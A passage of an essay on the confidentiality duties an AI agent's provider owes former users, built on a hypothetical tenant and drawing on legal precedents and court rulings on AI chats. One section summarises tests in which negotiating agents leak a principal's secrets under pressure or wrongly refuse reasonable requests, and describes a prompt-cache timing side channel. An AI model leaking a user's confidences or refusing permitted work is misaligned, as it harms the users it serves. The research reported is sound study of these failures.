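The provider could argue that Maya never confided the agent's guess about flats next to her office, so using it can't break her confidence. It could also argue, as with erasure, that the guess is its own work. The In-House Lawyer's *Whose confidential information is it anyway?* explains that a claimant has to be the person entitled to the confidence, a fourth condition that Megarry probably thought too obvious to mention. The condition comes from *Fraser v Evans* (1969), in which a consultant couldn't stop a newspaper from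 publishing a report he had written for the Greek government, because the confidence belonged to the government.

A medical diagnosis shows why we should reject this argument. A patient describes headaches, and the doctor works out that they come from a tumour. The patient never said so and may not have known, but the doctor still has to keep the diagnosis confidential, because it draws on what the patient confided and concerns the patient's life. The same is true of the agent's guess about Maya. If an unstated preference weren't confidential, a provider could also avoid its duty by having the agent rephrase a secret as an inference, for example by replacing "can pay £1,650" with "likely to accept up to £1,650".

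Maine's confidentiality statute refers to information "provided by the client", which may not include what an agent works out about the client. The American rules for lawyers avoid this problem by covering all information relating to the client's case, whatever its source.

### How lawyers, doctors and therapists keep secrets

Lawyers have the most detailed rules about former clients. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most American states have adopted in some form, treat disclosure and use separately. Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers from revealing information relating to a client's case without informed consent, with some exceptions. Rule 1.9(c) extends this to former clients, and also forbids lawyers from using the information to a former client's disadvantage unless it has become "generally known".

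The Association's ethics committee read this exception narrowly in a 2017 opinion. It said that information is generally known only if the public, or people in the former client's trade, widely recognise it. Being available in a court file isn't enough. So if Maya once mentioned her £1,650 limit in an online forum, a lawyer who had learned it from her still couldn't use it against her. The exception also covers only use, so even when information is generally known, the lawyer must still keep it confidential.

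Rule 1.9(c) is weaker than § 8.05 because it protects a former client only against harmful uses. But lawyers may still have to give up profits from harmless ones. According to *§6.2 Scope of the Ethical Duty of Confidentiality*, the American restatement of the law on lawyers adopts a rule from agency law that a lawyer who profits from a client's confidential information outside the practice of law, without consent, must account to the client for the profit.

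The table compares American lawyers, British doctors and American therapists. Consent from the client or patient permits disclosure in all three.

| | Lawyers | Doctors | Therapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the duty lasts | Indefinitely, including after the client's death | It continues after the patient's death | It continues after therapy ends and generally after death |
| Court order | The lawyer may comply, but should first raise any valid claim of privilege | The doctor must comply, disclosing only what is relevant | Federal courts recognise a privilege for therapy, and state rules vary |
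| Serious harm | The lawyer may speak to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial injury | The doctor may speak if silence would expose others to death or serious harm | Many states require steps to protect an identifiable victim |
| Records that must or should survive | Records of client money, for five years | NHS hospital records, usually for eight years after treatment, and GP records until ten years after death | Full records, for seven years under professional guidelines if the law sets no period |

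The exception to therapist confidentiality for threats of harm comes largely from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone their patient seriously threatens. Providers of agents may also want to warn someone in an emergency, but the exception gives them no reason to search former users' chats for threats.

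Clinicians keep records because the next doctor may need to know about a past seizure or a drug allergy, and because a patient may complain years later. Hospitals therefore usually refuse when a patient asks them to delete everything. A flat-hunting agent has no such reason to keep a record of Maya's health condition, since nobody will use its notes to treat her. Providers that compare their products to a trusted doctor should keep users' information confidential as a doctor would, but should not claim the right to keep it as long.

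### Whether a court can make the provider talk

Even a loyal provider may have to hand over a former user's conversations. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of 12 legal cases that had used chat histories. A duty of confidence doesn't normally override a court order, but privilege can, because it is a right to withhold information even from a court. Several judges have now ruled on whether privilege covers conversations with an AI.

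The first major ruling went against the user, Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges. He had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and the FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked him to use it, and he couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on chats and disclose them to third parties. American law separately protects "work product", meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, but Rakoff rejected that claim too because Heppner had acted on his own. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that the ruling left open what would happen with a non-public tool, a different privacy policy or a client following a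 lawyer's instructions.

Other American courts have been more protective of work product. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* reports that a week before Rakoff published his reasons, a Michigan judge refused to make Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself, hand over her AI materials. Dominguez Braswell (2026) took a similar view in Colorado in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, reasoning that people lose this protection by showing their work to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it, and that typing it into a chatbot does neither. She also thought users could reasonably expect some privacy from products designed to invite personal disclosures. Texas's business court agreed that sharing material with ChatGPT doesn't necessarily waive the protection, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs in on Discoverability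 of AI Prompts* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker reports a similar result in a New York state court.

These decisions conflict less than they first seem to because, as The Texas Lawbook explains, whether material counts as work product is a separate question from whether sharing it with an AI gives up the protection. None of the rulings protects Maya's rent limit, because she mentioned it while looking for a flat, not while preparing a lawsuit. If she later asked her new agent to draft arguments about the holding deposit, she would have a better claim in an American court to keep that conversation private.

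The law in Britain could be worse for her. *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), in which "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, concerned immigration lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases. One of them had also put client emails and Home Office letters into ChatGPT. The Upper Tribunal said that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. It contrasted such tools with closed ones such as Microsoft Copilot. Carter Camerons' *The court gave privilege and the court has taken privilege away* notes that guidance issued to judges in October 2025 treats public chatbots similarly.

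This is probably not right for every purpose. If it were, Maya's limit would have stopped being confidential as soon as she typed it, and her claim would fail at Megarry's first condition. A message to ChatGPT goes into a company's private storage, where the public can't read it, and "open-source" normally means that anyone can inspect a program's code. The barrister Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, also argues that lawyers should read the judgment in light of what the tools do with a document. The tribunal was considering what lawyers owe their clients and didn't have to decide what an AI company owes its users. A provider that told its customers their chats were private would struggle to argue that they had published them to the world.

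A provider can promise a former user that it will demand a valid order, challenge one that is too broad, hand over only what the order covers and, where the law allows, warn her first. Unless it has already deleted her chats, it can't promise that no court will ever see them.

### Rules for what remains

The provider should state in writing why it keeps each record and use the record only for that purpose. For example, it shouldn't use the log about the holding deposit to improve its flat-hunting agent, even if nobody outside the company would find out.

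Restrictions on access have to cover software as well as staff. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case, Alan Tillman represented himself and let an AI coding agent read a folder on his computer that contained Airbnb's confidential files. A court order required him to certify safeguards in writing before submitting such material to an AI tool. He said he had uploaded nothing. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that a Kansas judge ruled on 2 December 2026 that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files. By the same logic, Maya's provider shouldn't keep her log anywhere that its support agents, search indexes or training programs can read.

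Tillman also admitted that he couldn't vouch for the AI company's backups. A provider that sends retained records to a contractor has the same problem, so it should agree on terms with the contractor before sending them. Dominguez Braswell's order in the Colorado case is a good model. It requires the AI company to agree by contract not to train on the material, not to pass it on unless the service depends on it, and to delete it on request. Whoever uses the tool must keep written proof of these terms.

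The provider should log every time a person or program opens a retained record. Each entry should give the date and the reason but, like the provider's record of deletions, leave out the contents. Maya should be able to see the entries about her records. If the letting agency ever offers her a flat at exactly £1,650, those entries may be her only way to find out whether the price was a coincidence.

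When the provider decides to keep a record, it should also set a date or event that triggers the record's automatic deletion. The duty of confidence should last as long as the information remains secret and could still matter. Maya's rent limit may be worthless after a few years of rising rents, but her health condition could matter for the rest of her life.

| What the provider keeps | Only purpose | Who may open it | When it expires |
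|---|---|---|---|
| Log and messages about the deposit | Settling the claim | Named legal staff | When the claim is settled or it is too late to sue |
| Invoices | Accounts and tax | Finance staff | After six years |
| Recent login records | Detecting intruders | Security staff | After a fixed period, such as three months |
| Backups | Recovering from a failure | Recovery engineers, who delete her profile again after any restoration | When the provider overwrites them |
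| Erasure request and reply | Proving that the provider complied | Privacy staff | When nobody can still bring a complaint or claim about it |

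## Working for a new principal whose interests conflict with the former user's

Suppose that a year after Maya, a hypothetical user, left her provider, a letting agency starts using one of that provider's agents to price flats and deal with applicants. She applies for a flat listed at £1,500 a month. If her £1,650 limit leaks to the agency's agent, it could charge her up to £150 a month more, or £1,800 a year.

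Since May 2026, English law has banned letting agents from inviting or accepting offers above the advertised rent, so the agency couldn't ask her for the extra £150. But it could withdraw the listing and advertise the flat again at £1,650, or steer her towards more expensive flats.

The duty of confidence already forbids the provider to disclose or use her limit. Courts disagree about whether a former client can also stop her old adviser from working for the other side.

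### KPMG and Prince Jefri

The main English authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998). Prince Jefri, the Sultan of Brunei's youngest brother, was involved in a large lawsuit, and one of his companies hired the accountants KPMG to investigate for him. Over 18 months, KPMG did much of what solicitors usually do, such as interviewing witnesses, and learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it. The firm used 168 staff on the work, which ended in May 1998, and earned about £4.6 million.

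In July the Brunei Investment Agency (BIA), which the prince used to chair, asked KPMG to trace large sums that had left its funds. The investigation might well lead to him. KPMG reasoned that there was no conflict because he was no longer a client, and took the job without telling him.

KPMG did set up an information barrier, arrangements that keep one client's information from those who work for another. It chose staff who confirmed that they knew nothing confidential about the prince, although 11 of the 50 or so had done some work for him. In London the new team had its own room in a separate building and its own file servers. KPMG deleted all electronic information about the old project from its servers, and its solicitors held the paper files. The solicitors contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince, but couldn't trace another 23 who had left the firm.

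A judge stopped the work in September, the Court of Appeal disagreed, and the House of Lords stopped it again in November. Lord Millett, who gave the main reasons, said that a former client has to show two things, which the case summary *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* quotes:

1. The firm has information that is confidential to the former client, who hasn't agreed to its disclosure.
2. The information is or may be relevant to a new matter in which the new client's interests are or may be adverse to the former client's.

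The court should then step in unless it is satisfied that there is no risk of disclosure. The risk has to be "a real one, and not merely fanciful or theoretical", but doesn't have to be substantial. Taking reasonable care isn't enough, according to the summary of the principles in *Confidential Information* (2006), a legal blog post.

KPMG's barrier failed because the firm improvised it inside one department, where large, changing teams were used to working with each other. Lord Millett wanted barriers to be an established part of a firm's structure. Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) reported that the judgment's idea of separation included separate dining areas. But courts do accept some barriers. In 2006 the Court of Appeal applied the same principles and refused to stop the law firm LeBoeuf from acting in an arbitration.

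Lord Hope gave a practical reason for being strict. The firm can choose whether to take the new client, but the former client may never be able to prove how a secret got out or who passed it on. Maya would have the same difficulty proving a leak if the agency raised its price by exactly £150.

However, Lord Millett also said that a solicitor's fiduciary relationship with a client ends when the work does, and that only the duty of confidentiality survives. A firm can't act for the other side against a current client without both clients' consent, however good its information barrier, but the client loses that protection when the work ends.

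### Whether loyalty ends when the work does

The Court of Appeal in Victoria, Australia, took a different view three years later in *Spincode v Look Software* (2001). A law firm had acted for a software company since the company was founded, including in a dispute among its shareholders. The firm then acted for two of those shareholders in proceedings to wind the company up. The court upheld an order stopping the firm. The order rested on confidential information, but Justice Brooking added that loyalty forbids a solicitor to act against a former client in the same matter, even though the solicitor no longer has to do anything for that client.

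Zhou defends this rule in *Terminating Fiduciary Obligations* (2024). He points out that a fiduciary relationship doesn't rest on a contract alone, so ending the contract needn't end every duty. He also draws on the Australian judge Paul Finn, who argued that people can be liable for misusing a position of trust for as long as the potential for misuse remains. Older cases, such as *Carter v Palmer* (1842), fit this idea. In that case, a barrister who had negotiated over a client's debts later bought them cheaply. The court wouldn't let him enforce them, because he had learned all about them while working for the client.

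Zhou's case is strongest for knowledge that is hard to list. A solicitor learns how a client reacts to pressure and when the client tends to settle. The former client might struggle to identify this as specific confidential information, and the solicitor might use it without noticing. Zhou therefore thinks a court should presume misuse when a lawyer changes sides. An agent that knows Maya tends to give in when a landlord writes back twice has this kind of knowledge.

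In *Dealer Support* (2014), an Australian federal judge, Justice Beach, rejected the rule. A trade association had asked him to stop a law firm from acting against it in a dispute over a trade mark that the firm's predecessor had registered for the association. He found no risk that the firm would misuse confidential information and refused the request. He also considered Brooking's remarks unnecessary to the *Spincode* decision, though Zhou replies that Lord Millett's remark about loyalty was just as unnecessary to the decision in the KPMG case.

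Beach's other objections were more practical. Lawyers change firms and firms merge, so a broad rule would leave new clients with fewer lawyers to choose from. He also imagined a client who pays for a solicitor's work, finishes the matter and hires someone else for the next one. Five years later, another client wants to hire the first solicitor for a related matter. Beach questioned why the original client should have a say in the solicitor's future work when they never paid for one.

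Zhou answers that the rule covers only the same or a closely related matter, and that the former client can consent. Within those limits, though, the rule can apply for a long time. In *Sent v John Fairfax* (2002), the court barred a lawyer from a related matter about 14 years after the earlier work ended.

Freedom of choice is a serious objection to banning AI agents from acting against any former user, because a few companies may serve most of the population. If a third of the agency's applicants had once used the provider, the ban would stop the agency from using the agent with any of them. A ban limited to the same negotiation would affect very few of them. The presumption of misuse is also harder to justify for software, which can run without Maya's records.

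### The American rule on related matters

American lawyers have a written rule that goes further than the English one. Under Model Rule 1.9(a), a lawyer who has represented a client in a matter may not later represent someone else in "the same or a substantially related matter" if that person's interests are materially adverse to the former client's. The former client can allow it by giving informed consent, confirmed in writing. Section 132 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law Governing Lawyers* (2000) has a similar rule.

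Most disputes are about the words "substantially related". According to the official comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.9 Duties to Former Clients*, two matters are related if they involve the same transaction or legal dispute, or if there is a substantial risk that the lawyer would normally have learned confidential facts in the old matter that would materially help the new client. For example, a lawyer who has learned a businessperson's private finances can't represent that person's spouse in their divorce. But a lawyer who obtained environmental permits for a client's shopping centre can later defend a tenant there against eviction by the same client. Information from the old matter can also become obsolete.

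A former client who wants a lawyer disqualified doesn't have to reveal what the lawyer knows. *Disqualifying Lawyers from Suing Former Clients under the “Substantial Risk” Test* (Stephenson, 2021) shows why this matters by comparing two decisions from 2020. In Colorado, a law firm that had represented an insurer in 455 cases over 13 years joined a lawsuit accusing the insurer of treating a customer unfairly. The state's supreme court disqualified the firm because of what it would normally have learned from that earlier work. The court thought that demanding proof of what the firm knew could force the insurer to give away its secrets. Weeks later, Washington's supreme court allowed a firm to continue on similar facts, mainly because the events behind the old and new cases were different. Stephenson objects that former clients in Washington will have to disclose far more to get a lawyer disqualified.

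Maya needs the Colorado approach because having to prove in open court that her old agent knew she could pay £1,650 would reveal her limit to the agency.

The American rules also cover a firm that drops a client to take on a richer one. According to a Restatement comment quoted in conference materials from ICSC, a trade body for shopping centres, a lawyer can't turn a conflict with a current client into a conflict with a former one by withdrawing early. So if the provider had closed Maya's account halfway through her search so that it could win the agency's business, it should still have to treat her as a current user.

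### The letting agency under each rule

These rules were made for lawyers, and in KPMG's case for accountants doing lawyers' work, so they would cover an agent's provider only if a court extended them. Maya could quote Lord Hope, who said that the principles behind the decision apply to all kinds of work in which the relationship with the client is confidential. The table assumes that a court accepted this argument.

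| Rule | What Maya would have to show | Could the provider rely on a barrier? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bolkiah* | The provider still holds her limit, which may help the agency against her | Yes, if it leaves no real risk of disclosure | The agent may deal with her from behind an effective barrier |
| *Spincode* | The agency's dealings with her are part of the same matter as her old search, or closely related to it | No, only her consent would do | Barred if her old agent had already enquired about this flat for her, but probably allowed for a new search |
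| Model Rule 1.9(a) and § 132 | Her old agent would normally have learned facts that would help the agency | Generally not, without her written consent | Barred for as long as her limit is still useful |

None of them would completely stop the provider from serving the agency. The House of Lords let KPMG continue auditing the BIA, and the agency's agent could similarly go on dealing with every applicant except Maya.

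*Bolkiah* would help the former user less if the provider had deleted everything, because she couldn't show that it held anything confidential. That seems right, since nothing would be left to leak. The American test is stricter on the provider because it depends on what an adviser would normally have learned. A provider that could prove deletion should have a defense under that test too, though deletion is hard to prove when residual information may be recoverable.

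The size of Maya's possible loss doesn't affect Lord Millett's test. If the chance of a leak were 1%, her expected loss would be at most £18 a year, and a provider weighing costs against benefits would probably take the risk. It couldn't do so under *Bolkiah* if the risk was real. This seems justified, because the agency and the provider would benefit from the risk while Maya would bear the loss.

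People who shared an agent would have less protection from each other. In the High Court case *Singla v Stockler & Anor* (2012), Mr Justice Briggs explained that when two clients hire a solicitor jointly, the solicitor generally has no duty to keep what one says secret from the other. If Maya and her sister had used one agent to look for a flat together, neither could expect it to keep that search secret from the other if they later argued about the deposit.

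### When one model works for both sides

All this assumes that we can tell when the agency's agent is the one that used to work for Maya. This is easy with people but harder with AI agents, because an agent consists of a model, a memory and the company that runs both, and two agents can share any one of these while differing in the others.

Suppose the two agents use the same model but have separate memories. If the provider never trained the model on Maya's chats, the agency's agent has no more information about her than a stranger would. If the provider did train on her chats, separating the memories isn't enough, and it still has to test whether the model reveals her limit.

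Shared weights also cause a problem that doesn't involve secrets. If Maya's new service uses the same model, the agency could tell a copy to play a tenant's agent and practise against it a thousand times. It might learn that the model usually accepts the third offer. That would be unwelcome, but it wouldn't breach any duty to a former user, because the agency would be studying a product that anyone can buy. Maya's new provider should be the one to address it.

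The conflict is clearest when both agents can search the same memory store. They are then the same agent in every way that matters to Maya, even if they have different names and run on different models. Similarly, under the American rules for lawyers who change firms, a lawyer with general access to all of a firm's files is presumed to know about every client, while one who could open only a few files is presumed to know only about those clients. The firm has the burden of proof. For software, the permission settings would be the obvious evidence of access.

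A provider can also pass on what one customer taught it without sharing any notes. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a memory system that shares reusable experience among users and keeps their personal preferences separate. Its ethics statement says real services should get consent and guard against unintended sharing. The distinction between reusable experience and personal preferences is much like the one between skills and secrets, and it can be hard to apply. A lesson such as "applicants who need to live near the epilepsy clinic rarely walk away" sounds general but might have come mostly from Maya.

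Finally, the two agents could have separate memories and even different models, but the same provider. The provider would then be in KPMG's position. It can still open both sets of records, and it now earns money from the agency and none from Maya. If she were still a customer, the ordinary English rule would require both sides' consent. But a contract can relax that rule, as it did for the estate agents in *Kelly v Cooper*, who were free to act for competing sellers. Almost any provider's terms would relax it too, because a provider couldn't run a large service if its users were never allowed to deal with each other.

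### Why instructions are not a barrier

The simplest barrier would be for the provider to tell the agency's agent not to use Maya's note, but leave the note where the agent can read it. Recent tests suggest that this would fall well short of Lord Millett's standard.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, gave 13 models private facts about the person they were acting for and had another party press them for those facts. In one example, the private fact is that a seller who wants $15,000 for a used car would accept $12,000. An agent could fail by leaking this, giving in to pressure, hinting that the seller was in a hurry, or refusing the seller's reasonable requests. Nine models failed in no more than about 20% of runs, three failed in 54% to 75%, and one was in between.

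The three worst models leaked in only 3% of runs but wrongly refused in 67%. The nine better ones wrongly refused in 14% and leaked in 12%, which is a real risk, and on a fresh set of cases they leaked in 18%. Li and Shi also tried putting seven rules in the prompt and training smaller models further. With either method, versions that leaked less refused more, and none did well on both measures.

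Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, came closer to Maya's case. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and the constraints on the lease. Their test scores each reply by how much the other side could work out from it. If fact *i* has a severity weight wᵢ of 1, 2 or 3, and sᵢ measures how far the other side can recover it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), the leakage is

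L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose an agent is protecting a tenant's rent limit (weight 3), moving date (weight 2) and preference for a top-floor flat (weight 1). If a reply gives away the limit completely and hints slightly at the date (0.33), the leakage is (3 + 0.66) / 6, or 61%. One small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 37% before further training. Training against a simulated opponent reduced the leakage of models this size by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges. The improvement is large, but a court would want to know how often the trained model still leaks over a whole negotiation.

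Both tests used the current principal's secrets, so they don't show how often an agent would leak a former user's. An agent might be more careful with the secrets of someone it has been told to protect. Nobody would have told the agency's agent to protect Maya, and using her limit would help it do its job.

Other research suggests that the problem grows as agents serve more people for longer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that most language models learn to deal with one user at a time, so they don't reliably keep track of who may know what. It reports that models fail tests of this more often as conversations get longer. It also cites work by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of summaries of group meetings, despite explicit privacy instructions.

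In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), an agent acting for a user dealt with a support agent over many sessions. Agents without memory sometimes leaked more at the start, but agents with memory were leaking more by about session 35 and still were at the end. Filtering narrowed the gap, to 2 to 4 percentage points with the strictest filter. These figures come from a repeat of the main experiment with a different model playing the user's side, so the pattern doesn't depend on one model.

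Filters can also miss information that affects an answer without appearing in it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested whether an observer could tell from a model's routine writing that a particular memory, such as a pregnancy, had been in its context. In some cases the observer did better than chance even though the text never discussed the memory. A filter that searched the agency's messages for "£1,650" would miss an agent that had read the figure and used it to set the rent at £1,645.

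### Separating memory, indexes, caches and logs

The provider should therefore make sure that Maya's information never reaches the agency's agent. A model can't leak a note that has never been in its context or weights. In *Authorization Before Context* (2026), the system decides who may see a memory before the memory enters the model's context. In *Harness-MU* (2026), each sensitive item has a list of people who may receive it, and the conversation can't change that list. Ordinary software checks the list, so no one can get access to an item by persuading the model.

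This works only if the provider labels each memory with its owner when the agent writes it, and copies the label to every summary made from it. If a summary combines notes from Maya and another user, only someone who is allowed to see both sets of notes should be able to open it. The provider also can't rely on a general list of sensitive subjects. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) bases its test on a survey in which people disagreed about what was private, so one user may want to keep secret a fact that another would share.

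Customers' data can also mix outside memory. Many systems keep everyone's embeddings in one search index and filter out other customers' results after each search. A mistake in the filter could give the agency Maya's note. A separate index for each customer costs more to run, but a search on the agency's behalf can't return Maya's data, even if the filter is missing.

Caches are easier to forget. A cache holds recent results so that the system doesn't have to fetch or compute them again. In March 2023 a fault in caching software let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. A cache can also leak information through response times. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) found that seven companies, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all the customers of a model. A request could come back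 faster if somebody else had recently sent text with the same beginning, which gave a clue about what others had typed. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this, though the company then has to repeat some computation. These leaks matter more for current users, since most caches would have dropped Maya's text long before the agency arrived.

Her text may stay in logs for much longer. The provider should also keep each customer's logs separate, because separate memories and indexes won't help much if the agency's agent can search everyone's logs.

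Login details need the same treatment. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies how ownership labels in an agent's memory affect the misuse of one user's account on behalf of another. If the old agent had kept its access to Maya's email after she left, the agency's agent might be able to do her more harm than it could by guessing her rent limit.

An auditor who plants facts to test deletion can also look for them in other customers' accounts. *Who Remembers What?* does something like this with files such as a half-completed loan application. It checks separately whether the agent opened the file, whether a fact from it reached the text from which the system writes memories, and whether the fact ended up in another user's store. This is useful because a fact that gets through only the early steps in one test may reach another user's store the next time.

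The provider also has to separate its staff, so that the people who help the agency negotiate have no access to former users' records. It should set all this up before it has a conflict. KPMG built its barrier in a hurry when it got the new job. A provider that separates every customer by default can show that it didn't design its barrier to win the agency's business.

### Checking for a conflict without keeping a file on Maya

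Law firms find conflicts by searching a list of past clients. OBLIC's *Prof. Cond. R. 1.9* (2025) advises Ohio lawyers that a firm needs a former client's consent before it can act against them in a related matter. The provider can't directly copy the practice of keeping a client list, because Maya asked it to erase her data, and a permanent list of everyone who used its agents would itself be sensitive.

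The provider can check the agency's permissions without knowing anything about Maya. Before the agency's agent starts work, a program lists every data store the agent can read and confirms that each contains only the agency's data or public information. The check covers all former users, including those the provider no longer has records of.

That isn't enough if the agency's flat is one that Maya's old agent enquired about, because under the *Spincode* rule even a perfect barrier wouldn't allow the provider to change sides. For this the provider needs to recognise her. It could do so as follows:

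1. When she leaves, it turns her email address and phone number into fingerprints. A fingerprint is a string of characters that is always the same for the same input, but that nobody can turn back into the input directly.
2. It stores the fingerprints with a broad category ("housing") and an expiry date, and nothing else. Her rent limit and health condition don't belong there.
3. When the agency's agent is about to deal with a named applicant, a separate program makes fingerprints of the applicant's details and compares them with the list.
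4. If there is a match, the program tells a member of the provider's privacy staff. It tells the agency and its agent nothing.

The fingerprints have to depend on a secret key, which the provider stores separately from the list. Otherwise anyone who stole the list could fingerprint every possible phone number and look for matches. British mobile numbers start with 07 and have nine more digits, which makes a billion possibilities. A computer that tries 100 million a second would get through them in ten seconds.

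Fingerprints are still personal data for a provider that holds the key, so it needs a lawful reason to keep them and has to tell Maya about them. It should delete them when it deletes the last record that could hurt her. It would delete most of her data soon, but it could keep the log about the holding deposit for years. If she would rather have no fingerprint, the provider should normally respect that, after warning her that it may not recognise her later. The check will also miss her if she applies with a new email address and phone number.

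The answer can also reveal information. If the provider told the agency that it couldn't act against this applicant, the agency would learn that Maya was once a customer and might guess that the provider knows something useful. It could even submit a long list of names to see which ones the provider refused. The provider should run the check only for real applications, limit how many the agency can submit, and give the same neutral explanation for every refusal, including those caused by technical faults.

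The provider should also avoid learning too much from the agency too early. Lawyers have this problem when a prospective client tells them secrets. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 492* discusses how to avoid receiving information at a first meeting that would later disqualify the firm, and Bloomberg Law reports the ethics committee's view that lawyers who gather information without limits fall short of the required standard. To check for a conflict, the provider needs to know who the applicant is and which flat is involved, but not the lowest rent the landlord would accept.

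### Consent, refusal or a barrier

If the check finds Maya, the provider has to decide whether to ask her permission, refuse the work or rely on its barrier.

To give informed consent, Maya has to know who the new customer is and how the conflict could hurt her. But the agency may not want applicants to know which AI service it uses, so the provider needs the agency's permission before it can ask her. Maya may also feel that she has no real choice, because the agency can let the flat to somebody else if it finds out that she refused. The provider should therefore contact her itself, keep her answer from the agency and treat silence as a refusal. It should ask about this particular flat or negotiation rather than rely on its terms of service.

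The provider should refuse if it can't show that its barrier works, or if the agency's work belongs to the same matter as Maya's old search and she hasn't consented. The matter would be the same if her old agent had already discussed the same flat with the agency on her behalf. Refusing needn't disrupt the agency's work much. The D.C. Bar has considered whether lawyers can avoid a conflict by limiting their part in a case, and the same approach could work here. The agent could arrange Maya's viewing and leave the rent negotiation to a member of the agency's staff. Maya would have to get the same neutral treatment as other applicants, so the agency should have a standing arrangement for passing some negotiations to a person.

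In other cases, an effective barrier should be enough. If Maya is looking for a different flat a year later, and the agency's agent can't reach anything she told the provider, a ban would restrict the agency while giving her little protection. This approach is closer to *Bolkiah* than to the American rule. The American rule makes sense for people because they can't prove what they have forgotten, but a provider can show a court exactly which data stores an agent could read.

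A provider that relies on a barrier should tell the former user about it. An American law firm may sometimes act against a person without their consent even though one of its lawyers learned secrets from them, if they never became a client. According to Thompson Hine's *ABA delivers guidance on reasonable measures*, the lawyer must have avoided learning more than necessary and must take no part in the new work and no share of its fees, and the person must get prompt written notice. When Maya leaves, the provider could tell her that it also serves letting agencies and explain how it keeps their agents away from her records. If it later finds a specific conflict, it should tell her about that too, as far as its duties to the agency allow.

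The agency also deserves to know what limits the agent works under. Under the American rules on current clients, which the New Hampshire Judicial Branch publishes, a lawyer's duties to a former client can limit the lawyer's work for a new client enough to create a conflict of interest. The provider should say in its contract that its agents never use one customer's information for another. The agency couldn't reasonably object. Even the BIA, which was trying to recover a fortune, accepted that it had no right to make KPMG use the prince's secrets.

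If Maya's limit reaches the agency's agent anyway, the provider should stop the agent from dealing with her, tell her what happened and have a person set the rent again without the figure. She shouldn't have to prove how the leak occurred, because the provider has all the logs. If its records show that the agent opened her note before the rent rose from £1,500 to £1,650, the provider should have to prove that the rent rose for another reason, or repay her the £150 a month.

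## When the profile passes to a buyer, an employer or an heir

In Maya's hypothetical case, the letting agency has so far only been a customer of her old provider. If the agency bought the provider, an information barrier would do little to protect her, because the agency would own the records on both sides. Her profile could also pass to an employer that had supplied the agent, or to a relative after her death.

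### Toysmart's promise never to share

When a company runs out of money, its customers' data may be one of the few things it can still sell. Christopher Bradley writes in *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* (2023) that fear of lawsuits or a bad reputation might keep a healthy firm from selling the data, but that a failing firm has less reason to care about either.

The online toy shop Toysmart had promised never to share customers' information with third parties. When it failed in 2000, it tried to sell its database, which included children's names and birthdates. The FTC sued, alleging that Toysmart had misled its customers.

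Under a settlement that the FTC announced the same month, Toysmart could sell the database only with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related market that agreed to keep Toysmart's privacy promises. The buyer would need customers' consent before using their old information in a new way. If the bankruptcy court didn't approve such a sale or a reorganisation within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the data.

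The commissioners accepted this by three to two. Orson Swindle dissented, objecting that "'never' really means never". Sheila Anthony, the other dissenter, thought that choosing a similar business was a poor substitute for asking the customers. Her objection is even stronger for a personal agent. A buyer in a market related to flat-hunting might well be a letting agency, which would have more reason than almost anyone to use Maya's £1,650 limit against her.

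In the end, a Disney subsidiary that owned 60% of Toysmart agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 to have the database destroyed, according to *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001).

### What the US Bankruptcy Code requires

In 2005 Congress added rules on selling personal data to section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code. If a company's privacy policy forbids passing personal data to outsiders when it files for bankruptcy, it can sell the data only if

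1. the sale is consistent with the policy, or
2. the court approves the sale after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, taking account of the circumstances and finding that nobody has shown that the sale would break other laws.

The ombudsman is an independent person who advises the court on the sale. Section 332, reproduced in Justia's *Consumer privacy ombudsman* (2020), requires the appointment at least seven days before the hearing, so the ombudsman may have only a week to work out what an agent has learned about millions of people.

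A company can avoid these rules by telling customers from the start that it may sell their data along with the business. The Code also defines personal information narrowly, as identity and contact details, such as a name, home address or email address, and linked information that would help someone identify or contact the person (GPO, 2017). Maya's rent limit wouldn't help anyone identify or contact her, so a company might argue that it could remove customers' names and sell their preferences without following the rules.

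### The sale of 23andMe

The genetic-testing company 23andMe, which had about 13 million customers, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. A nonprofit run by its co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, offered $305 million for the business. More than 30 states objected at first, and five still opposed the sale when the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved it that June (*In re 23andMe Holding Co.*).

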